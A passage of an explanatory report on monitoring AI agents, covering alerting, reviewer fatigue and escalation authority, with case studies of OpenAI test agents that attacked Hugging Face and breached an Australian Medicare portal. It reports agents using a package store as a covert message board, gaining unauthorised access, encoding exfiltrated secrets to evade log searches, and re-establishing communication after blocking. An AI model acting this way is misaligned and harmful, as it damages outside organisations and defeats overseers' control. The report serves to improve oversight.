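A test event is a harmless action sent through the whole system to check that every expected record appears. The retailer could refund one penny to its own account each hour, with a reference that identifies the test, and then look for the refund in the platform's trace, the processor's log and the monitoring vendor's store. Once a day, the retailer could make the test break a rule, such as by naming the wrong one of two accounts it owns, and check that an alert arrives. If the record reaches the platform's trace but not the vendor's store, the retailer can start looking for the fault between those two points.

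Datadog's researchers found the Copilot Studio gap by creating an agent, performing the actions that Microsoft documented as logged, waiting 24 hours for slow entries and comparing the log with Microsoft's list. Testing again after a repair is just as important. After Microsoft fixed the Copilot file-access defect, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reported a new test in which the log again included the names of the files that Copilot had used.

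One successful retest does not prove that a repair will last. All four kinds of Copilot Studio entry appeared when Datadog retested in October 2025, but two were missing again by November. Those two later appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. If a log recorded an event half the time, a single test would miss the fault half the time, while five tests would all pass only about 3 per cent of the time. The retailer would need about 300 test events to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a rarer fault that loses 1 per cent of records at random.

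Test events also cover only the agents and routes that someone thought to test. Copilot's log was correct for ordinary requests, so a company that repeated one standard request every day could have passed its test throughout the year before the fix. Tests should vary as much as the real work does.

A silence alarm covers the time between tests by alerting someone when an expected source stops sending records. The difficulty is deciding how long to wait. If refunds arrive at random at an average of λ a minute, gaps longer than *t* minutes occur at a rate of

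$$\lambda e^{-\lambda t} \text{ per minute}$$

At six refunds a minute, an alarm that goes off after one minute without a recorded refund would give about 21 false alarms a day. Setting it to three minutes would reduce that to about one in 20 years. Real refunds slow down at night, so the limit has to change with the hour. This kind of alarm won't work for an agent that handles two refunds a day, so the runtime should instead send a short "still recording" message every minute.

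These alarms detect a source that stops, but not one that keeps sending incomplete records. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead of crashing, and that ordinary monitoring of speed and error rates can't trace the cause. During the Copilot defect, entries kept arriving, but without file names. The retailer should therefore also track how often important fields are empty. If the share of refund records that include the payee drops from its usual 99 per cent to 80, something has changed, even if the number of records is the same.

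### Monitoring by level of risk

Few companies can afford to examine everything. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend that companies monitor each agent according to the harm it could do. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, which they compare to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors.

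The potential gain is large. Suppose the retailer can examine a fifth of its agents' actions, and it classes a tenth of them as high-risk. A random choice would include a fifth of the harmful actions. If the retailer instead examines every high-risk action, it has enough left to examine one in nine of the others. If a share *h* of the harmful actions is in the high-risk group, the share it examines is

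$$h + \frac{1-h}{9}$$

With *h* at 90 per cent, the retailer examines about 91 per cent of the harmful actions. If it has misjudged the risks and *h* is only 50 per cent, it still examines about 56 per cent. It would do worse than choosing actions at random only if *h* fell below 10 per cent. Monitoring by risk can therefore work even when the retailer judges risk fairly poorly, provided that it also examines some of the low-risk actions.

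A company that doesn't monitor the low-risk group at all may never learn that it misjudged the risk. OpenAI had directed its monitors at the work it considered most dangerous, but the attack on Hugging Face began elsewhere. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs in which models at least as capable as its Sol models use tools. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

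The retailer could make the same mistake with the £84 refund. A rule that classes refunds under £100 as low-risk considers only the amount, but the customer loses her money however small the sum. If the agent can choose the payee, the retailer could class every refund as higher-risk until the processor restricts payees. The retailer should also report coverage separately for each risk level, because a single figure of 20 per cent could mean that it had examined all the dangerous actions or none of them.

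Risk levels also go out of date when agents gain new powers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents used. An agent that could only look up orders when the retailer classed it as low-risk may be able to issue refunds a year later. A new tool or permission should therefore trigger a fresh assessment before the agent can use it.

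## How an alert reaches someone who can stop the agent

Checking every high-risk action protects customers only if somebody acts on what the monitor finds. Suppose the retailer's refund monitor detects, five minutes after the agent's request, that the £84 is going to an account that doesn't match the order. The monitor can't cancel payments, so its alert has to pass through several people at three companies before someone cancels this one. Each handoff takes time and can lose some of the evidence.

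### The path of one alert

In the table, the retailer's product team runs the refund monitor, the outside vendor's product keeps the queue of alerts, and the retailer's security team supplies the reviewers. The times are invented but plausible for a weekday afternoon.

| Step | Owner | What may be lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | Product team | The order and the chat, if the alert gives only a rule's name and a refund number | 5 minutes |
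| Software merges it with other alerts about the same refund | Monitoring vendor | Verdicts that disagree, if the case keeps only one score | Seconds |
| The case waits in a queue | Monitoring vendor | The chance to cancel, if the payment settles first | 90 minutes |
| A reviewer judges it | Security team | The reviewer's doubts, if the form offers only "true" or "false" | 6 minutes |
| The reviewer gives it a severity | Security team | The kind of fault, if the next reader sees only "low" | 1 minute |
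| A manager with authority reads it | Product team | Most of the evidence, if it arrives as a one-line message | 60 minutes |
| The manager has the refund cancelled | Payment processor | The reason, if the request contains only the refund number | 10 minutes |
| Others affected hear about it | Customer service and the platform | The cause, if the case closed as "refund cancelled" | Hours or days |

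The retailer cancels the refund after 172 minutes. If the payment settles after three hours, that is only eight minutes before settlement, and at two in the morning the manager would probably read the message too late. The case waits unopened for 150 of the 172 minutes. A tool that halved the reviewer's six minutes would therefore save only three minutes, while letting the reviewer hold the refund without asking the manager would save an hour.

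People often neglect the last step because the money is already safe. But the platform's owner needs to know about the fault, because the runtime may be dropping account numbers for other shops too. The customer is also still waiting for her refund.

### A thousand alerts for nine bad runs

The wait in the queue depends on how many other alerts are in it. Suppose the retailer's agents together complete 200,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. The monitor catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 199,990 good runs, or about 1,000. The share of alerts that are true is then

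$$\frac{9}{9 + 0.005 \times 199{,}990} \approx 0.9\%$$

Judging 1,009 alerts a day at six minutes each takes about 101 hours, which requires 15 people reviewing for seven hours each. Each person would judge about 67 alerts a shift and see roughly three true alerts every five shifts.

Most of this monitor's alerts are false because bad runs are so rare, even though the monitor is fairly accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey, traces this point to Axelsson's earlier work on detecting computer attacks. For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 good runs.

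Security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks, have long had this problem. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from just one of the security tools a company used. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) repeats a figure of 4,484 alerts a day for the average security team, but this deserves little weight because it comes from a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a security vendor. Hospitals have the same problem. The same paper cites studies in which 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid.

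Ranking alerts helps even when nobody can reduce their number. Uetz and colleagues compared ranking methods on eight datasets from one company's network and four test environments. They measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one. Ranking by the severity label on each detection rule scored 0.72 on average. A combined score reached 0.92 by also considering how many alerts affected the same machine or user, how varied and rare they were, and whether they recurred at regular intervals.

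If those averages held for the retailer's 1,000 false alerts, a typical true alert would rank below about 80 of them under the combined score, 280 under severity labels and 500 in random order. One reviewer would need 8, 28 or 50 hours to get through those false alerts and reach the true one. Fifteen reviewers sharing the work would need about half an hour, just under two hours, or more than three hours.

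The gain might be smaller for refunds, because a single refund to a stranger may set off only one alert, while a network attack often sets off several different alerts on one machine. Results also varied between the data sets, especially for severity labels.

### Tired reviewers

The workload calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a true alert when they see it, but alert fatigue makes this less likely. The 2026 survey defines a centre as having alert fatigue when any of three measurements exceeds the limit the centre has set: the share of alerts that nobody judges, the share of harmless alerts that analysts mark as malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift.

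Some of the best recent measurements of how people review agents' work come from programming. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a longer queue than slower reading. Over the same months, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects.

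Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the drop in comments, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved and their code needed fewer comments.

Better displays may not help as much as reviewers believe. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When people saw the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. A retailer that judged such a display by speed or by its reviewers' opinions would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem of missed errors.

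Reviewers at least need to see what an action did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. An alert that reads "issue_refund, rule 14" has the same defect. The alert should instead show the account in the order and the account in the payment side by side. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight* also describes a long-term study of analysts using language models in a working security centre, which advised giving analysts evidence instead of a recommended verdict.

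Sending reviewers more alerts could let more bad actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set limit of cases, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the limit was 25 cases and the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. The result follows from an assumed rate of tiring, not from tests with people, so it shows only that the effect is possible.

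The retailer can apply the same reasoning to its own monitor. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 7 of the 10 bad runs but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones. The reviewers would have 207 alerts a day, or about 21 hours of work. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of true alerts when rested and 60 per cent when overloaded, they would stop 6.3 bad runs a day under the stricter setting and 5.4 under the original one. The retailer needs to know how accurate its reviewers are under each load before it can choose a setting.

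*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends finding this out by planting known failures among the real cases. If each of the 15 reviewers received one planted case a day, the retailer would have 300 results after 20 working days. Real alerts would supply only about 180 true cases in that time, and nobody would know which ones the reviewers had missed. The framework also recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company has to add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones.

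*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks. Both measures take little effort, but reviews can also get faster because the reviewer has become more skilled, so the planted cases are a better test.

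### The person with the evidence and the person with the authority

In the refund case, someone who reviews an alert and correctly identifies a bad refund may still be unable to stop it. The reviewer's team can revoke the agent's credentials, but only the processor can cancel the payment, and probably only customer service is allowed to write to the customer.

According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the evidence, the authority to act, and procedures for escalation and repair. Here the reviewer has most of the evidence, the manager has the authority to act, and the processor has the power to intervene. The reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge the evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that reviewing an agent's decisions takes both subject expertise and skill at sorting alerts. A security analyst may not know, for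 example, that the shop lets customers change their refund account by phone.

The manager may have a reason to leave the agent running, such as a bonus that depends on fast refunds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its output is approved.

*Risks and Controls* proposes giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool, reverse actions that aren't yet final, or switch the work to manual. If a retailer doesn't want every analyst to be able to halt all its refunds, it could instead grant standing permission, a written rule that lets a named role take a limited action without asking anyone. The retailer could tie each permission to a severity level, as in this example.

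| Severity | Facts that set it | First action due within | Standing permission | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One doubtful refund, not yet settled | 30 minutes | Any reviewer may hold that refund for a day | Software holds the refund |
| Medium | Two or more refunds with the same fault, or money already with a stranger | 15 minutes | Any reviewer may pause the refund agent for an hour | Software pauses the agent and calls the manager |
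| High | The agent uses access it doesn't need, or interferes with monitoring | 5 minutes | The security shift leader may stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Software revokes the credentials |

The levels depend on facts because people disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer marked 45 safe, while the pragmatic one marked 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but a level defined as "serious risk" would leave them a lot of room to disagree.

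Software has to assign each alert a provisional severity level before anyone reads it, or the most urgent alerts will wait with the rest. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a version of OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its end, assigned it a category and a severity, and alerted the teams that would investigate.

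The time limits should run from when the monitor raises the alert. If they ran from when a reviewer opened it, the security team could meet every limit while cases waited 90 minutes in the queue. The limits also have to apply to the other owners. A reviewer's permission to hold a refund is useless unless the processor has agreed to accept the request from somebody in that role at any hour.

### Stopping before anyone knows the cause

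Suppose the monitor finds two refunds to strangers within ten minutes and nobody knows why. The fault may be over, or it may be affecting every long conversation. Let *p* be the probability that it is still active, *L* the loss per hour if it is, and *K* the cost per hour of pausing. On average, pausing is cheaper if

$$pL > K$$

The agent handles 360 refunds an hour. If each delayed refund costs the retailer 50p in extra calls and complaints, a pause costs £180 an hour. If an active fault sends 5 per cent of refunds to strangers, at an average of £84 each, the retailer loses £1,512 an hour on 18 refunds. It should therefore pause the agent whenever *p*, the probability that the fault is still active, is above about 12 per cent, even if its engineers think the fault has probably gone.

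For an agent that cancels stolen bank cards, the answer may be the opposite. Each agent's owner should decide this in advance, because a reviewer with a 15-minute limit has no time to estimate the consequences.

The retailer could sensibly pause all refunds, find the cause of the fault, and then release the refunds it could not have affected. Holding only the refunds whose payee differs from the one on the order would delay fewer refunds, but it assumes that the retailer already understands the fault, which may lie in the order itself.

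Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop everything it started. *Risks and Controls* describes sub-agents that continue to run unseen after someone terminates the agent supervising them. It recommends that a shutdown signal pass down to every sub-agent, and that each have a time limit after which it stops by itself. Before the runtime shuts down, somebody should also save the text it holds, because the platform's log doesn't include that text.

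### What executives, boards, customers and regulators receive

Few people outside the teams involved will read an individual case. An executive might receive weekly counts by severity, and an immediate message if losses pass a set threshold. A board might get one chart a quarter. The customer gets a notice about her own refund, which probably doesn't mention that other people lost theirs. A regulator receives the incident reports that the law requires, which cover only events above a legal threshold.

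The total number of alerts is useful for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but it hides small changes. The retailer's monitor raises about 7,060 alerts a week, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 84 in either direction. If refunds to strangers rose from two a week to eight because the platform had started to shorten conversations more, the six extra alerts would not stand out in the total. A separate count of refunds to strangers would reveal the change, because chance alone would raise that count to eight or more only about once in 900 weeks.

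The retailer should therefore report alerts by type of fault as well as by severity. However, someone who watches 100 types will see a jump that large by chance every couple of months. Reviewers also have to record the type when they close a case, and they will do this badly if they have 67 cases to finish.

Thresholds have a similar weakness. If executives hear only about losses above £5,000, they would not hear about 50 refunds of £84 to strangers, which total £4,200. A threshold based on the number of customers affected would catch this.

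Summaries could also include a few whole cases. Each month, the retailer could pick three closed alerts at random and show the responsible executives the order, the payment, the reviewer's decision and how long each step took. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but executives could learn from them that reviewers spend 30 seconds on each alert or that cases wait overnight for a manager.

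Regulators and other companies learn even less. *Risks and Controls* notes that public databases of AI incidents record harms only once they are public, and concern for reputation discourages companies from reporting more. They therefore contain dramatic failures, such as a coding agent deleting a live database, but few of the subtler ones that companies discover internally. If a shop's platform had already caused the same refund fault elsewhere, the shop would probably not hear of it.

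### Structural secrecy at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of Columbia in 2003. In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure concealed the seriousness of problems from those who might have intervened. Serious problems can stay hidden in this way from the people responsible for oversight even when others in the organisation know about them and nobody lies or withholds a document.

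Both accidents began with faults that engineers had seen for years. Hot gas eroded the rubber O-ring seals in Challenger's booster rockets, and foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the shuttle. The design allowed neither, but after each early occurrence engineers and managers examined the damage and judged it acceptable, and each judgement became a precedent for the next. The warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without. Some warnings seemed too unusual to recur, and others became so frequent that they looked normal.

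Senior NASA officials depended on the project teams for their analysis. The teams told them the risk was acceptable, and the four-level review before each launch confirmed that conclusion. Official lists didn't correct it. The commission that investigated Challenger found that NASA's list of critical items had so many problems on it that each one seemed less serious.

The same could happen on a small scale at a retailer. A reviewer sees that the runtime has dropped part of a conversation, finds that the refund was correct anyway, and closes the alert as harmless. Other reviewers follow that decision, and the monthly report counts the alerts as false. By the time a dropped line causes an £84 refund to go to a stranger, the product manager has read several such reports. A similar process may explain why OpenAI failed to grasp what one of its teams had noticed in May 2026, but the public account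 is too brief to establish that.

The burden of proof also mattered. The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan says NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe, but in both cases the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The retailer can guard against this by letting a reviewer pause the agent on suspicion and requiring the product team to show evidence that it is safe before restarting it.

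NASA's response to the first accident is also relevant to who should employ reviewers. The commission wanted an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each centre still got their funding from the projects they oversaw. A review team funded from the refund product's budget would be in much the same position.

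The analogy has limits. Vaughan warns that hindsight makes the flaws easy to see and hides the accidents that the same organisation avoided. She also studied two disasters, and disasters alone can't show how often similar structures work well. NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before Challenger, so its engineers had to judge each fault from a few cases, whereas the retailer has 200,000 runs a day and can count how often a dropped line leads to a wrong payment. NASA could order its departments to report to one another, but the refund agent's owners are separate companies. Some of them have commercial reasons not to disclose a fault, so the retailer may face deliberate secrecy as well as structural secrecy. The engineers' last warning about Challenger reached managers who could have delayed the launch, so a fuller report alone would not have prevented the launch.

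## How incidents of 2026 were detected and reported across owners

Two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI staff who could have stopped the test investigated a warning and advised that the test could go on. Hugging Face detected the attack from its own records but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Another week passed before the two companies realised they were investigating the same event.

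OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well its models could hack, not to serve customers. It used a set of exercises called ExploitGym and ran the agents without some of the safeguards its products have. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), preliminary experiments suggest that the production software and instructions can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these exercises. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would do the same.

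The division of records carries over to deployed agents. OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning and commands, while Hugging Face could see only what they did to its servers. The refund platform and the payment processor divide their evidence in much the same way, although the processor would at least know from the credential whose agent it was dealing with. OpenAI still took a long time to work out what was happening, even though it owned the model, the runtime and the test machines and so held records that would be split among several companies for a refund agent.

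### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI's test agents could fetch software from an internal package store, and many of them used the same credential, so an entry in the store's log under that credential would not show which agent had made it. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems around that time, but OpenAI's report does not identify anyone the team told.

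On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. They had the right evidence and could have acted on it, but they may not have found the hacking alarming because the run was a hacking test.

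Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went out of service. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had created an unauthorised account and gained administrator control. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software, on 6 July.

OpenAI also reports that, eight days after responders identified the message board, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or understand its significance. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

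Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but agents running a model it had trained while the first message board existed found another way to communicate. That model was behind most of the later attack.

### Hugging Face's detection and disclosure

According to OpenAI's records, a Hugging Face production server first returned confidential settings to an agent at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on Monday, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the first disclosure.

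Several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack. According to the company's explanation, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), nobody connected the signals or rated the alerts severe enough at the time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the eventual detection to language models that sort through security records, and to links between the signals they picked out. The two accounts are consistent if the signals were connected only later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

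After learning of the attack, Hugging Face reconstructed it in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions, 44 per cent of them on that Saturday. The timeline begins on 9 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, so the investigators evidently also had records from outside the company.

Even complete logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded the data they sent out. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encoding. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face on the need to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new paths.

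Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. A retailer that plans to use a hosted model to investigate its agents should test beforehand whether the provider will accept records that contain attack commands.

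Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. It did not know which model the attacker had used, so it could not identify an operator to contact.

### How the two investigations met, 17 to 20 July

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's systems already held the evidence that its agents were responsible. The agents had been requesting Hugging Face files through the package store since 8 July and had posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on their message board. Hugging Face's notice described a swarm of autonomous agents in short-lived sandboxes, running on software that looked like a tool for security research. That description closely fits OpenAI's tests, but it could also have described a criminal group or another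 laboratory.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal credentials. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, over five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a protected store, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and one agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

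While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI examined files that its agents had saved in somebody else's account at an outside storage service, which it calls Organization 1. Among them were Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what followed from a talk that OpenAI gave. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own agents. Three details matched:

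| Detail | In OpenAI's records | In Hugging Face's records |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Among the files its agents had saved | Stolen in the attack and already replaced |
| A hostname | The name of its own package store | Found during the investigation |
| An account at Organization 1 | The place where its agents had saved files | Found during the investigation |

Nobody had created these details to link records, and both sides had to disclose something before they could compare them. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If it already had the hostname on 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection that day by comparing their findings.

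OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, but stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models had stopped. However, one version was still available because it was missing from the company's list. OpenAI later identified that version and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack appeared on 27 July, two weeks after the agents' last action. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to it. The agents had also used a user's account at Organization 1 and a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. OpenAI's report doesn't mention an alert from either company, although both presumably had some record of the traffic.

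### OpenAI's lessons and its plan of action

OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. One lesson in the report is that safety controls must be independent of one another, because agents may find a flaw in any single control or attack the controls themselves. Another is that the response needs both security and safety staff, because agents' misbehaviour may not fit the categories either group uses.

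Besides aiming to monitor every use of a model that is connected to tools, OpenAI's plan of action sets two time limits:

- OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.
- If the teams that are paged cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

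If each step took the full 30 minutes, a pause would come an hour after the monitor flagged the problem. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, and on tools to stop every run of a particular model or test at once.

If the 12:03 alert on 19 July had paged the teams as severe, the second rule would have required them to pause the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which Vaughan found was missing before the Challenger launch.

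It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June. The scan was real, but a responder might still have called the alert false because scanning seemed normal in a hacking test. The plan partly deals with this by listing behaviours that should trigger escalation, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board would have qualified as one of these behaviours, whatever the responders thought of the scan.

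The plan also requires OpenAI to decide who may pause work, who coordinates notices to affected outsiders and who approves a restart, so a named person would have to approve a restart like the one on 7 July. But the plan sets no deadline for telling an outside organisation that an agent has entered its systems.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its old records for other misbehaviour, and the review found an intrusion that the victim had missed. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines in Australia gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence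 that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government described the impact as relatively minor.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, Australian time, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August, which may be the US date.

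OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", said a model had used it to read internal files and create a small test file, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Staff found the email at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They began confirming the weakness on 14 September and finished on the 15th. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and three national bodies responsible for cyber security and AI safety learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

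OpenAI reported both a weakness and its exploitation in an email to an inbox meant for reports of weaknesses. The choice of inbox probably affected the speed of the response. An agency can reasonably spend a few days checking whether a reported weakness exists, but if someone has already exploited it, the agency also needs to preserve its logs and find out whether anyone else got in.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long and had written only to a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Both criticisms are fair. OpenAI documented the intrusion 54 days after it happened and emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The announcement came 14 days after the email, 97 days after the intrusion.

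The 29-day delay is the hardest to excuse, because only Services Australia could repair the portal or search its logs for other intruders. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what its agent had done. However, it published its plan of action on 26 August, two weeks after documenting the Medicare intrusion and about two weeks before sending the email.

A contract could not have set a deadline here, because the agent had chosen the portal itself. A retailer whose agent might do the same could at least decide in advance who will look for the right contact at an affected organisation, and could follow up any message to a general inbox with a phone call.

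### Where the delays arose

The table measures the delays in both cases. Some of the periods overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Case | From | To | Delay | Broken link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI team sees messages and internet use, about 26 May | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July | About 54 days | The warning did not lead to a lasting stop |
| Hugging Face | Network-scan alert, 27 June | The same | 22 days | Staff with authority let the run continue |
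| Hugging Face | First production settings disclosed, 11 July | Agents' last action, 13 July | About 58 hours | Nobody connected the signals in time |
| Hugging Face | Public disclosure, 16 July | The companies connect their investigations, 20 July | 4 days | Neither company had compared its records with the other's |
| Hugging Face | Credential alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the runs the same day | 5 hours 34 minutes | No rule required a pause while staff investigated |
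| Medicare | Intrusion, 18 June | OpenAI has documented it, by 11 August | Up to 54 days | Neither side's monitoring had caught it |
| Medicare | OpenAI has documented it | Email to Services Australia | At least 29 days | The organisation able to repair the portal did not know |
| Medicare | Email arrives, 10 September | Staff find it, 11 September | 35.5 hours | The notice went to an inbox that staff checked once a day |
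| Medicare | Email arrives | Prime Minister's office learns of it | 9 days | Officials outside the agency were not told while it confirmed the weakness |

OpenAI took either 54 days or under six hours to respond to the Hugging Face attack, depending on which warning is counted as the first. Counting 54 days assumes that someone in May could have recognised the messages between agents as the start of an attack. The team that saw them had no earlier case to compare them with, and OpenAI has not published how many other odd behaviours its staff noticed that month and correctly ignored. Without that number, nobody can work out how many harmless runs OpenAI would have had to stop to catch this one.

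Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI interrupted the agents' activity on 5 July by taking the package store offline, but they were back on the internet less than three days later. An earlier pause would have helped only if someone had kept the tests closed until they found out why the agents were communicating.

The evidence also comes largely from the companies involved. OpenAI wrote the account of its own decisions, and noze observes that Hugging Face's timeline is the victim's report, not an outside investigation. OpenAI did bring in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed the agents' behaviour. In the Medicare case, the government's emails and messages are a useful check because officials wrote them at the time, before anyone knew how the events would be seen.

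Known incidents may also make detection look better than it is. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted a search of old records. A company that keeps its agents' records for only 30 days could not have done that search in August, because the records from June would have been gone.

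## Central, vendor-run and federated arrangements compared

Monitoring can fail whether one company holds the records or several do, as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. A company that deploys an agent can choose from at least five arrangements, which differ mainly in where the records go. That determines who can compare one owner's records with another's.

### Five arrangements and their data flows

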